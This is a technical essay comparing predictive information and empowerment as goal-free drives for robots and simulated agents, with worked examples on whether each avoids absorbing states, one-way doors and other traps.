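# Do agents that maximize predictive information avoid traps and keep their options open?

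## Predictive information, empowerment and what counts as a trap

Predictive information and empowerment are quantities from information theory that researchers use to drive robots and simulated agents that have no assigned task. Predictive information (PI) is how much information an agent's past sensor readings carry about its future ones. Empowerment is how much influence the agent could have over its future readings. Both are goal-free objectives because they depend on the agent's own sensors and actions, not on a reward signal or a designer's list of good and bad outcomes. Psychologists and roboticists call such drives intrinsic motivations. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) state the question behind all such drives in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*: "Under minimal assumptions, how should an agent act?"

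An agent that maximizes empowerment prefers states from which it can reach many distinguishable futures, so it steers away from states in which it can do nothing. The definitions give some reason to doubt that an agent that maximizes PI would be as cautious, even though PI uses the same mathematics and surveys of such drives often list the two together. The definitions also show that "trap" covers several situations that need separate answers.

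### The sensorimotor loop, entropy and mutual information

Both quantities assume that an agent interacts with its world through a sensorimotor loop. Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, describe this loop as a cycle of four variables. The state of the world at time t, Wₜ, determines the sensor reading Sₜ. The reading updates the agent's memory Mₜ, and the memory determines the action Aₜ through a rule called the policy or controller. The action and the old world state together produce the next world state, which determines the next reading. The agent's body fixes the links from world to sensor and from action to world. The controller is the part that learning can change. Many PI experiments leave out the memory, so the action depends only on the current reading.

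Readings and actions vary, and entropy is the standard measure of how much. For a variable S that takes the value s with probability p(s), it is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

in bits. A variable with k equally likely values has log₂ k bits.

Take a robot on a ring of four tiles, coloured red, yellow, green and blue, with a sensor that reads the colour underneath. At each step the robot tosses a coin: heads, it moves one tile clockwise; tails, it stays. Over a long run it spends a quarter of its time on each tile, so someone who knows nothing else about it faces log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the next reading. Someone who knows that the present reading is red can narrow the next one down to red or yellow, which leaves 1 bit. The present reading was therefore worth 2 − 1 = 1 bit. That difference is the mutual information,

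I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is symmetric: Y tells exactly as much about X as X tells about Y. It also carries no information about causes, since two variables with a common cause can share many bits without either affecting the other.

### Predictive information

PI is the mutual information between the past and the future of the sensor stream, I(past; future). The name goes back to Bialek and Tishby's note *Predictive Information* (1999), and the full theory to Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001). They wanted a measure of the complexity of a time series, and had no agent in mind. Their formula is

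I(past; future) = H(past) + H(future) − H(past and future together).

A stream of coin tosses has high entropy, but its PI is zero because the entropy of two stretches together is just the sum of their separate entropies. PI leaves out this randomness and measures only structure. As the observed stretch grows longer, PI can stay finite, grow logarithmically or grow as a power law, depending on how much there is to learn about the process behind the data. Bialek and colleagues assumed that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time. This assumption is reasonable for a spin chain but awkward for an agent that may enter a trap and never leave it.

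Roboticists turned PI into an objective for behaviour in 2008, building on homeokinesis, an earlier principle under which a robot acts so that an adaptive model of its world predicts well. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that mechanisms with prediction as the goal tend to settle the agent in stable, predictable surroundings unless the designer adds something to keep the behaviour rich. PI needs no such addition because it can be large only when the agent has a varied past to predict from.

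Most robot experiments use one-step PI, the mutual information between two successive readings:

I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ).

The first term measures how varied the readings are. The second measures how unpredictable the next reading remains once the present one is known, so a lower value gives a higher PI. PI is zero for a robot that stares at a blank wall, because its readings never vary, and for a robot whose sensor delivers pure noise, because its readings vary as much as possible but can't be predicted. The robot with the coin has a PI of 1 bit. If it always stepped clockwise instead of tossing the coin, its readings would keep their full 2 bits of variety and become fully predictable, which would raise its PI to 2 bits, the maximum for four colours.

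One-step PI captures all the predictive information when the latest sensor reading contains all the information the past holds about the future. Otherwise it misses some of the structure, as with a sensor that shows position but not speed. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, introduced another variant, time-local PI (TiPI), which they compute over a short moving window, given the sensor state at the window's start.

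None of these versions depends on what the sensors mean. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), which used PI to generate a robot's behaviour, notes that the robot compares its sensor channels purely as carriers of information. The calculation treats a camera pixel and a bump sensor the same way, and presumably would treat a damage sensor that way too.

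### Empowerment

Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle in the house, and they decide this without imagining the rest of their lives with and without it. Being prepared seems good in itself, or at least a good stand-in for whatever turns out to matter later. Empowerment is an attempt to measure this preparedness, and "option keeping" here means preferring states with more such options.

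The idea comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They treated the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The sender is the agent's motors, the receiver is its own sensor some steps later, and the question is how many bits could get through. Information theory has a standard answer, the channel capacity, which is the mutual information between input and output for the best possible choice of input probabilities. For an agent in world state w and a horizon of n steps, empowerment is

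Eₙ(w) = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ | Wₜ = w),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions.

In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings that the agent can bring about in n steps. On an open grid, an agent that senses its own position and can stay put or move in four directions can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits for one step and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits for two. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of zero. The agent must also be able to sense its influence. In Chen and Prokopenko's example of a box on such a grid, a box that the agent can push but not see adds nothing to its empowerment, and neither does the position of a box that it can see but not push.

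Three later papers vary the details but keep the maximum over actions. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) keeps the n-step form given the present state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) handles continuous sensors and adds observation noise, because a perfectly precise sensor would make the capacity infinite. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, let later actions depend on earlier results and look at the whole path instead of its endpoint.

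Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call that maximum "a device for scoring the state", and it does not describe what the agent will do. An agent driven by empowerment uses the scores to choose where to go next, but it may never choose its actions with the probabilities that achieve the maximum.

### Potential flow and actual flow

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who invented empowerment, compared it directly with PI in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008). They argued that empowerment measures a potential flow of information and PI an actual one. Empowerment covers only information that the agent itself could inject into the world, while PI includes information from any source. Empowerment is therefore a property of a state, given the agent's body, whereas PI depends on the controller in use.

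The robot on the ring shows how much the two measures differ as a result. It can stay, step clockwise or step anticlockwise. The table lists the measures' one-step values over a long run, in bits.

| Situation | Variety, H(Sₜ₊₁) | Unpredictability, H(Sₜ₊₁ given Sₜ) | One-step PI | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always steps clockwise | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Coin toss between clockwise and staying | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
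| Picks one of the three actions at random | 2 | 1.58 | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| Always stays on one tile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Dead motors, on a turntable that moves it one tile per step | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Working motors, sensor that shows random colours | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first four rows use the same body and ring and differ only in the controller. PI ranges from 0 to 2 bits across these rows, but empowerment stays at log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits because the robot can reach three tiles whichever controller it has. A parked robot that could drive off therefore has the same empowerment as one that is driving.

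The turntable is the opposite case. The robot can do nothing, but its sensor readings are identical to those of a robot that circles under its own power. Both streams are equally rich and predictable, so they have the same PI.

In the third row, a robot that picks its actions at random sends the full 1.58 bits from its motors to its sensor, given the tile it starts from. The robot that always steps clockwise sends none, because its action never varies. The clockwise robot therefore has the highest PI without using the channel that empowerment measures, while the random robot uses that channel fully and has a PI of only 0.42 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the information flowing from actions to outcomes can never exceed empowerment. PI can exceed it, as the turntable shows, because the information PI measures can come from the world instead of the robot's actions.

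Experiments with less artificial systems gave similar results. In *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, Candadai and Izquierdo (2020) evolved 100 small neural networks to generate a rhythm and impose it on their environment. They then played the recorded rhythms to 100 random networks that could not affect the signal. The two groups held similar amounts of information about the next moment of the signal, though only the first group had produced it. In a second test, networks trained to judge whether one signal was larger than another held about as much predictive information as random networks that could not do the task. To tell the groups apart, Candadai and Izquierdo had to trace, step by step, where the information came from. They measured the information between neural activity and the future stimulus, which is slightly different from PI in the sensor stream,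 so their result supports the point about sources by analogy.

Chen and Prokopenko computed PI and empowerment for the Ising model of magnetism, a grid of small magnets (here 50 by 50) that each point up or down and tend to align with their four neighbours. They treated each magnet as an agent that senses its energy relative to its neighbours and either flips or does not. With strong coupling between neighbours, the grid settles with nearly all magnets aligned. Almost nothing flips, so the readings hardly vary and PI is close to zero. Empowerment is then at its highest, because a flip against four aligned neighbours would clearly change the magnet's own reading. With weak coupling, the magnets flip all the time and PI is higher, but a magnet's neighbours are more often split two against two, in which case a flip changes nothing the magnet can sense.

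The simulation is also relevant to the controller. Chen and Prokopenko ran it under two standard rules for when a magnet flips. Changing the rule moved the peak of PI from near the model's critical point to zero coupling but left empowerment unchanged. A magnet does not choose its coupling or learn anything, so this is limited evidence about agents, but it is a clear case in which the best setting for one measure is close to the worst for the other.

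Biehl and colleagues write predictive information (PI) and empowerment in a common notation, in which the agent scores a planned sequence of actions. The PI score is the mutual information between the next few readings and the few after those, given the plan. The empowerment score is the channel capacity the agent would have after carrying out the first part of the plan, meaning the most information that further actions, not yet committed to, could convey about a later reading. Only the empowerment score includes a maximum over actions that the agent may never take.

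Empowerment measures what an agent's actions could cause, so calculating it requires a way to isolate their effects, as Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged in 2008. One way is to give the agent a model of its world that it can reset to the same state and try again. PI requires only the sensor readings the agent already receives, and a robot can estimate it while running.

### Three kinds of trap

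The most severe trap is an absorbing state, a state the agent cannot leave, whatever it does. If one of the four tiles were covered in strong glue, it would be absorbing, and the robot's empowerment there would be zero at every horizon.

A closed set of states is one that the agent can move around in but never leave. Suppose a one-way door leads from the ring into a room with only two tiles. The robot can go back and forth inside the room, but its one-step empowerment is 1 bit, down from 1.58 bits on the ring. A closed set counts as a trap only if it offers fewer options than the agent had before. Without this condition, the whole world would count as a trap, because the agent can never leave it.

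An attractor is a state or cycle that the agent keeps returning to under its current controller, though another controller might leave it. A robot that turns left whenever it meets a wall may circle in the same corner indefinitely, even though one right turn would free it. Motor noise may eventually push it out of the corner. An attractor counts as a trap when escape takes very long relative to the time the agent can run, which may be only an hour for a robot on battery power.

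Glue and one-way doors are traps because of the world and the agent's body, whereas the corner is a trap only in combination with a controller. The robot in the corner can turn right, so its empowerment may be ordinary even if it has been there since morning. PI does change with the controller, so a learning rule that raises PI could in principle break the habit. Whether it would depends on whether circling in the corner yields less PI than the alternatives.

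Empowerment also depends on the horizon over which it is computed. Klyubin and colleagues computed ten-step empowerment for a cart with a pole hinged on top, where each action pushes the cart left or right. When cart and pole start at rest, empowerment drops abruptly to zero once the pole leans past a critical angle, even though it has not yet fallen, because none of the 1,024 possible sequences of pushes affects where the pole ends up. With a horizon of one or two steps, empowerment might drop to zero at a different angle, and a trap whose effects appear only after the horizon does not enter the calculation.

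### Entering, leaving and surviving

A drive can keep an agent out of traps only if it makes the agent score the far side of the one-way door lower while the agent is still on the near side. Empowerment suits this because it assigns a value to each state, including states the agent has never visited but can model. Predictive information is measured for a controller over a period of time, so how it scores the door depends on the period chosen and on whether the agent has any experience or model of the room.

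Helping an agent leave a trap is different from helping it avoid one. An agent can leave only attractors, since absorbing states and closed sets are inescapable by definition. Leaving an attractor doesn't require foresight, but the drive must change the agent's controller enough, and soon enough, to get it out. A drive that does this well could still lead the agent into an inescapable trap, such as glue.

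Avoiding traps and continuing to exist are separate matters. A robot can avoid every pit yet have no reason to stop someone from removing its battery, and a robot bolted to a wall may run for decades. Researchers working on empowerment account for death through a modelling choice. Klyubin and colleagues suggested in 2005 that once an agent is dead, for example because a predator has eaten it, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment falls to zero. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment and death as equivalent and speak of "a natural drive for death aversion". The definition of PI has no corresponding rule. It takes a stream of readings with a past and a future, so if the stream stops, someone has to decide what to substitute for the missing readings.

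## How empowerment keeps options open, and when it does not

Empowerment assigns a score to each state, and an agent needs a rule to turn those scores into behaviour. Nearly all experiments use greedy maximization. This rule reliably keeps agents out of pits as long as they can predict what their actions do, but it is less reliable with one-way doors, wind and gambles. Empowerment is therefore a lower standard for judging predictive information (PI) than the phrase "keep your options open" suggests.

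### The greedy rule

At each step, the agent

1. predicts the state that each available action would lead to,
2. computes the n-step empowerment of each predicted state, and
3. takes the action that leads to the highest value.

The agent then repeats the procedure from wherever it has ended up. If an action can have several outcomes, the agent averages their empowerment, weighted by probability. *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (Papala, Polani and Tiomkin, 2024) applies this version to simulated cars on a single-lane road. Each empowered car observed only the distance and speed of the car in front, and chose the speed with the highest average empowerment. A car stuck close behind a slow one has few distinguishable futures, so its empowerment is low. Traffic flowed better in most conditions, even when only a fraction of the cars followed the rule.

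The agent looks n + 1 steps ahead, one real step and n hypothetical ones. Klyubin and colleagues stress that it does not plan any further than that. The agent climbs to the nearest peak in the scores and stays there.

### A pit in a grid

The agent on the open grid still has five actions (four moves and staying put), but one cell is now a pit with no way out.

Far from the pit, the agent can reach 13 cells in two steps, so its two-step empowerment is still log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. Right beside the pit, it can reach only 12, which gives log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits. It can't reach the cell directly behind the pit in two steps because it would have to cross the pit. The pit itself still counts as reachable because ending up in it is a distinguishable result. Once the agent is in the pit, all 25 sequences of two actions end in the same place, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

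An agent two cells from the pit therefore scores a step towards it at 3.58 bits and staying put at 3.70, so it does not take the step. An agent placed right beside the pit scores falling in at 0, staying at 3.58 and the other three moves at 3.70, so it walks away. The agent avoids the pit because it could reach fewer cells from in or beside it, not because the calculation marks pits as bad.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) applies the same rule to a simulated bicycle that falls over unless the rider keeps correcting it. A lean of more than 12 degrees counted as a fall, and no action had any effect after that, so the fallen bicycle was in an absorbing state with zero empowerment. The rider had five actions and compared all 125 sequences of three. Without any instruction to stay upright, it kept the bicycle upright for the full 20 seconds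 from a wide range of starting leans. In many of the runs that failed, the bicycle was already falling too fast for any rider to save.

If a pillar replaces the pit, the agent can't enter that cell or pass through it. Next to the pillar, the agent therefore loses two reachable cells instead of one, and its empowerment is log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits. Salge and colleagues describe the same kind of dip around a box that an agent cannot push. Empowerment is slightly higher next to a pit than next to a pillar because the pit counts as a reachable cell.

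### One-way doors and the horizon

The agent is now in a long corridor, one cell wide. A one-way door partway along drops any agent that goes through it into the middle of a closed room of five by five cells. A hall with thousands of cells lies far along the corridor, well out of range.

| Where the agent is | Cells within two steps | Two-step empowerment (bits) | Cells within four steps | Four-step empowerment (bits) |
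|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corridor, far from the door | 5 | 2.32 | 9 | 3.17 |
| In the corridor, one cell from the door | 6 | 2.58 | 22 | 4.46 |
| At the door | 10 | 3.32 | 30 | 4.91 |
| In the middle of the room | 13 | 3.70 | 25 | 4.64 |

With a two-step horizon, the score rises at every step through the door, so an agent that wanders near it will go through and give up the hall for a room of 25 cells. The middle of the room scores the same as the middle of the hall, since both have 13 cells within two steps. So even an agent that planned to collect as much empowerment as possible over its whole life would have no reason to prefer the hall.

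With a four-step horizon, the agent stops at the door and stays, because from there it can still reach both the corridor and the room. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a grid of two rooms joined by a narrow opening. With a short horizon, empowerment was high in the opening and in the middle of each room. With a longer horizon, the high values were concentrated around the opening.

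Consider a finite world without chance, where the agent senses the whole state, can always stay put, and looks far enough ahead to cover every state it could ever reach. An agent that maximizes empowerment would then never take an irreversible step, however useful. Any state it can reach after a step, it could also reach before, but after an irreversible step it can no longer return to the state it started from. Staying put therefore gives higher empowerment, so the agent stays. Keeping options open is the same as keeping things reversible only in this limit. With a shorter horizon, the agent may give up many distant options for a few extra nearby ones.

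Long horizons, however, require much more computation. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains that the number of action sequences over n steps is the number of actions raised to the power n, so five actions make 25 sequences over two steps and almost ten million over ten. It also points out that each state's empowerment is calculated separately, without using results from neighbouring states. Methods that learn from reward carry the effect of a distant loss back from state to state, but a loss one step beyond the horizon has no effect on a state's empowerment.

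Long horizons also make the scores more alike. Salge and colleagues consider a maze of 100 cells and a horizon of 100 steps. The agent can get from any cell to any other, so all cells score the same and the agent has no reason to go anywhere. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful to find any structure in the world. This makes it harder to produce interesting behaviour, but it matters less for avoiding traps, since a pit in that maze would still score zero.

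For smooth physical systems with weak motors, empowerment can be calculated without the heavy computation of listing action sequences. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, calculate how much a small push at each moment would shift the later state, and obtain empowerment from the resulting matrix. This let them use a half-second horizon with one-millisecond steps, which was enough to balance several kinds of pendulum with no reward. Their analysis also shows that, for such systems, empowerment is highest where the system is most sensitive to the agent's actions, which is often in precarious states. In their approximation, the system amplifies random disturbances in the same way as the agent's pushes, so a state with many options can also be one in which accidents have large effects.

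### Irreversible outcomes count as options

The agent stops at the one-way door partly because the closed room adds to its score while it can still be entered. At any fork, empowerment counts each irreversible outcome as an option until the agent takes one and loses all the others.

Jung and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, A and D. State 3 is absorbing, so it has zero empowerment. In state 2, A keeps the agent where it is and D sends it to state 3. These two outcomes are distinguishable, so state 2 has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon, even though one of them is a dead end. A greedy agent in state 2 always picks A and so avoids the dead end.

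State 1 is more worrying, because an agent with a one-step horizon is almost indifferent there between a safe action, A, and one with a 20% chance of leading to the absorbing state, D. A keeps the agent in state 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it to state 2. D moves it to state 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to the absorbing state. The one-step empowerment of state 1 is about 0.78 bits, so under the averaging rule A scores 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.80 bits and D scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 bits. With a two-step horizon, the empowerment of state 1 rises to 1.12 bits, and the agent clearly prefers A, which scores 1.11 bits to D's 0.80.

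The near tie arises because empowerment gives death a score of zero, the lowest possible, but adds no further penalty. An agent that falls into an absorbing state loses only the bits it would otherwise have had, and a good enough chance of a better position can outweigh that loss.

Empowerment also doesn't measure what the options are worth. Ji and colleagues compare two starting states. The first lets the agent reliably reach either of two absorbing states. The second lets it aim at any of three states, but it sometimes lands in the wrong one. The first has higher empowerment, but if every outcome is equally likely to carry the reward, the second is the better place to wait for an agent that will later learn which one does.

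They also prove a guarantee in the other direction. It applies to a world with finitely many states, where each state's reward is drawn independently at random with the same spread. If an agent has learned a set of skills and then picks the best one for those rewards, its average gain is at least about half the information, in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats), that its choice of skill carries about where it ends up. High empowerment therefore gives an agent some readiness for unknown goals. The guarantee fails if the rewards vary mainly in ways that the agent can't control. It also fails in continuous worlds with smooth rewards, where an agent may have arbitrarily many distinguishable futures that are all very close together and have nearly the same reward.

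### Wind, feedback and process empowerment

The usual calculation has another weakness in noisy worlds. It scores a state by fixed action sequences that the agent would carry out without observing the results, so it underrates an agent that could correct its course along the way. Without noise this makes no difference, because the agent can work out in advance everything it would have seen.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, replace fixed action sequences with policies that react to each new reading. Their main test is a grid in which a bridge three cells long, with water on both sides, connects a cramped area to an open one. An agent that enters the water cannot leave, and wind sometimes moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Under the usual calculation, empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge and recovers only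 on the far half, because most fixed sequences end in the water. A greedy agent therefore never starts across. Process empowerment rises steadily along the bridge, so the agent has a reason to cross.

A rising score does not mean that the agent should cross or that crossing is safe. If the wind controls 30% of the moves and the bridge is one cell wide, each step on it has a 15% chance of drowning the agent. The usual calculation underestimates what the agent can do, but in this case the underestimate keeps it out of the water.

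In a second test, a preset controller pushed the agent to the right along a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. The controller alone got stuck in the horseshoe, an attractor, from a third of the starting rows. Tiomkin and colleagues then mixed in some greedy empowerment steps with a three-step horizon. Without noise, both versions of empowerment steered the agent around the obstacle. When 20% of moves were random, only process empowerment worked. In a third test, the preset controller drove around a racetrack but steered off it at a few points, into absorbing states. With 25% noise, the usual version of empowerment failed almost completely, while process empowerment kept the agent largely in control.

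Process empowerment has a side effect that matters for PI. It measures how much the actions and the intermediate readings together help to predict the final reading, and the intermediate readings can help even when the agent has no influence. Suppose the robot with dead motors is on a turntable that has a 50% chance of turning by one tile at each step. Over two steps, the robot's ordinary empowerment is zero, but its process empowerment is 0.5 bits, because knowing where it is after one step helps to predict where it will be after two. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their value includes such effects of chance, and say that a purer version does not yet have an equally convenient algorithm. The form that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use would give this robot zero, because at each step it counts only the information that the actions add to what earlier states already provide.

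### Where the model comes from

The greedy rule works only if the agent can predict the effects of its possible actions, including those it never takes. The empowered cars in the traffic simulation could do this because their model included the rules of the road and how often other drivers braked at random.

An agent can learn the model as it acts, but then it has to visit unfamiliar states. Jung and colleagues did this for a pendulum. Where the learned model's prediction of an action's result was uncertain, they raised the score towards the maximum possible empowerment so that the agent would explore. The agent learned to balance the pendulum within three rounds. But nothing irreversible can happen to a pendulum, and the simulation reset it every 500 steps. In a grid with a pit, the same bonus would make the unexplored pit one of the most attractive cells, unless the agent had already learned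 from elsewhere what pits do.

Many current methods avoid the need for a model by rewarding the influence an agent actually has, which Ji and colleagues call effective empowerment, instead of the influence it could have, which they call potential empowerment. They illustrate the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that maximizes potential empowerment climbs to the top and stays there, because it can take any route down. An agent that maximizes effective empowerment learns skills that each take it down a different side. This is a good way to learn a range of skills, but it gives up options that the first agent keeps. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an agent rewarded for effective empowerment may settle in a small area where it can switch between many states. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximizes potential empowerment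 at scale in complex continuous worlds, so most large systems described as maximizing empowerment are not trained to keep their options open.

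## Which traps predictive information rejects and which it accepts

Predictive information (PI) depends only on the sensor stream, so two situations that produce the same stream get the same score, even if the agent can leave one and not the other. A trap scores zero if its stream is constant or purely random, but a trap with a varied, predictable stream can score higher than a place the agent can leave.

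### Constant streams and the dark room

If a robot is stuck in glue and its sensor shows the same colour at every step, its predictive information (PI) is zero, like that of the robot that faces a blank wall. An agent that maximizes PI therefore has reason to prefer almost any other place.

This is less trivial than it looks, because a related family of theories has trouble with the same case. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses theories in which the brain's overarching principle is to minimize surprise. The surprise of a reading is −log₂ of its probability, and its average over a long run is the entropy. An agent that only minimized surprise should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, but animals don't do this. One reply is that surprise depends on what the agent expects, so an animal that inherits an expectation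 of light and food would find a dark room very surprising. Another is that an agent that plans far enough ahead will first gather information, for instance by turning on the light.

An agent that maximizes predictive information (PI) gains nothing by staying in a dark room. PI is H(future) − H(future | past), and both terms are zero there. A surprise minimizer does well in the room because it only has to keep H(future) small. Little and Sommer (2011) point out in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* that a surprise minimizer should visit as few states as possible, whereas a PI maximizer picks actions that make its readings change often but predictably. Biehl and colleagues cite a 2013 commentary by Little and Sommer for its comparison of PI with entropy minimization.

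The argument shows that PI maximizers avoid monotony, which is different from avoiding danger. Little and Sommer accept Friston's point that visiting few states may be valuable when an agent can survive in only a few. If a flood leaves only one cupboard in a building dry, a robot that sits still in it has a PI of zero, the same as a robot stuck in the glue.

Predictive information (PI) is zero in every absorbing state, even if the sensor is noisy, at least along a single run. In the sensorimotor loop, each sensor reading depends only on the present state of the world. Once that state stops changing for good, the readings are independent draws from a single distribution, so they carry no information about each other. Pooling runs that end in different absorbing states changes the calculation. A state is absorbing only if the whole world has stopped changing. A robot glued to a tile with a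 view of traffic is in a closed set of states rather than an absorbing state, because the traffic keeps moving.

### Noise

Coin tosses have zero PI, and *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* shows that this holds even for a biased coin. A coin that lands on one side 70% of the time has an entropy of only about 0.88 bits per toss. Someone who always bets on the likelier side wins 70% of the time, but watching earlier tosses doesn't improve their odds.

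A trap that shows only static is therefore as unattractive to a PI maximizer as a dark one. This is an advantage over drives that reward surprise itself, because static keeps producing surprise indefinitely. Empowerment is also zero in both traps, since no action changes anything the agent can sense. Predictive information and empowerment differ in traps where the sensory input is neither constant nor random.

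### A carousel that the agent can't leave

Suppose an agent is on a carousel that shows it eight pictures in a fixed order, one per step, whatever it does. Over a long run, each picture makes up an eighth of the readings, so their entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Each picture determines the next, so the PI is also 3 bits. Empowerment is zero at every horizon because the agent's actions don't affect which pictures it sees. This carousel and its variants below are worked examples, not published experiments.

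The alternative is a free room with four possible readings and four actions. Each action produces a different reading from anywhere in the room, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Its one-step PI is at most the entropy of four readings, which is also 2 bits, and reaches that value only if the agent cycles through all four in a fixed order. If the agent picks its actions at random, its PI is zero.

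An agent that maximizes empowerment chooses the room, which has 2 bits of empowerment, over the carousel, which has 0. The carousel has more one-step PI, 3 bits compared with at most 2 in the room, so an agent that maximizes one-step PI chooses the carousel and gives up all control over what happens next.

The same holds for cycles of any length. *Synchronizing to Periodicity* (Feldman and Crutchfield, 2002) explains that a sequence that repeats every P steps has a PI of exactly log₂ P bits, the information needed to know where in the cycle the sequence is. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) calls this phase information. A closed set can therefore have a higher PI than a free region if it offers more distinguishable readings in a predictable order.

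By the same rule, small closed sets score low on PI. The two-tile room behind the one-way door allows at most 1 bit of one-step PI, compared with 2 bits on the ring of four tiles. In the corridor example, two-step empowerment led the agent to give up a large hall for a closed room of 25 cells. Long-run PI is higher in the hall, which is the better choice. If the agent senses its position, the room allows at most log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits of one-step PI, while a repeated lap of 2,048 cells in the hall gives 11 bits. To use long-run PI, the agent would need a model or experience of both places and would have to average over runs that include whole laps.

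The figure of 2 bits for the free room assumes either one-step PI or a controller without memory. An agent with memory could repeat a 16-step pattern using only the four readings, and its full PI would be log₂ 16 = 4 bits, more than on the carousel. One-step PI would be zero if each of the 16 ordered pairs of readings occurred once in the pattern, because the present reading would not help predict the next.

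A poor sensor can hide the carousel's pattern in the same way. Feldman and Crutchfield compare three sequences of zeros and ones that repeat every eight steps. A light sensor that registers only whether each picture is dark or bright could produce such sequences. Counting pairs of neighbouring symbols gives the one-step values.

| Repeating pattern | Full PI (bits) | One-step PI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
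| Eight different pictures | 3 | 3 |
| 00010101 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 00000001 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 00010111 | 3 | 0 |

In the last pattern, zeros and ones are each followed by a zero as often as by a one. An agent that maximizes one-step PI would therefore score this carousel the same as coin tosses and choose the free room. It would make the safer choice only because its sensor and its measure were too crude to detect the pattern.

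Time on the carousel doesn't reduce its PI either, which stays at 3 bits indefinitely. Little and Sommer distinguish exploration driven by stimulation, which is how they describe PI, from exploration driven by learning, in which the agent seeks observations that will improve its model of the world. The learning drive weakens as the model improves, so an agent that had memorized the eight pictures would gain nothing more from them. They suggest adding the two drives together, and compare them to play and investigation in children. Their simulations tested the learning drive and excluded any randomly generated world in which some state could not be reached from another, so the results don't show how either drive handles a closed set.

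### Scores from a known starting state

The carousel's 3 bits measure an observer's uncertainty about which picture will come first. Feldman and Crutchfield ask how many readings an observer who knows the repeating pattern needs to find its phase. The average is 2.25 readings for the pattern 0001, while a single reading is enough for eight different pictures. After that, the observer can predict every later picture with certainty, so seeing one picture can't reduce uncertainty about another. A deterministic carousel therefore has a PI of zero when its starting state is known.

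The time-local PI (TiPI) of Martius and colleagues takes the starting state as given, so the carousel scores zero. This doesn't show that TiPI detects traps, because an agent that goes through the four readings of the free room in a fixed order also scores zero. Once the start is known, PI can be above zero only if the stream contains some randomness.

Suppose, then, that the carousel sometimes slips. At each step it shows the expected picture with probability 0.9. Otherwise it jumps to one of the other seven at random and continues from there. Given the present picture, the uncertainty about the next one has two parts:

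- whether the carousel slips, which is worth 0.47 bits, and
- where it lands if it does, which adds 0.1 × log₂ 7 ≈ 0.28 bits.

These add up to 0.75 bits. All eight pictures still appear equally often over a long run, so one-step PI is 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 bits, which is still more than is possible in the free room.

Now suppose that the picture two steps back is known. The time-local score is then

I(Sₜ₋₁; Sₜ | Sₜ₋₂ = s) = H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₂ = s) − H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁).

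Two steps after a known picture, the carousel shows the expected picture with probability about 0.81, and the uncertainty is about 1.23 bits. Seeing the picture in between reduces the uncertainty to 0.75 bits, so the score is about 0.48 bits. The score is above zero because a slip at the first step still affects the picture at the second. If the carousel slips only 1% of the time, the score falls to about 0.09 bits. With a longer window, the known start matters less and the score rises towards 2.25 bits.

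In the free room, an agent that follows a fixed order scores zero, less than on the slipping carousel. It can do better by tossing a coin at each step. If the readings are numbered 0 to 3, the agent can use the coin to choose between 0 and 1 when it is at 0 or 2, and between 2 and 3 when it is at 1 or 3. After two steps, all four readings are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the reading after the first step narrows them down to two, which leaves 1 bit. The score is the difference, 1 bit, which is the most that four readings allow with this window. So the room can have a higher TiPI than the carousel, but only if the agent randomizes in a suitable way. The score would also be 1 bit if the room's machinery tossed the coin and ignored the agent.

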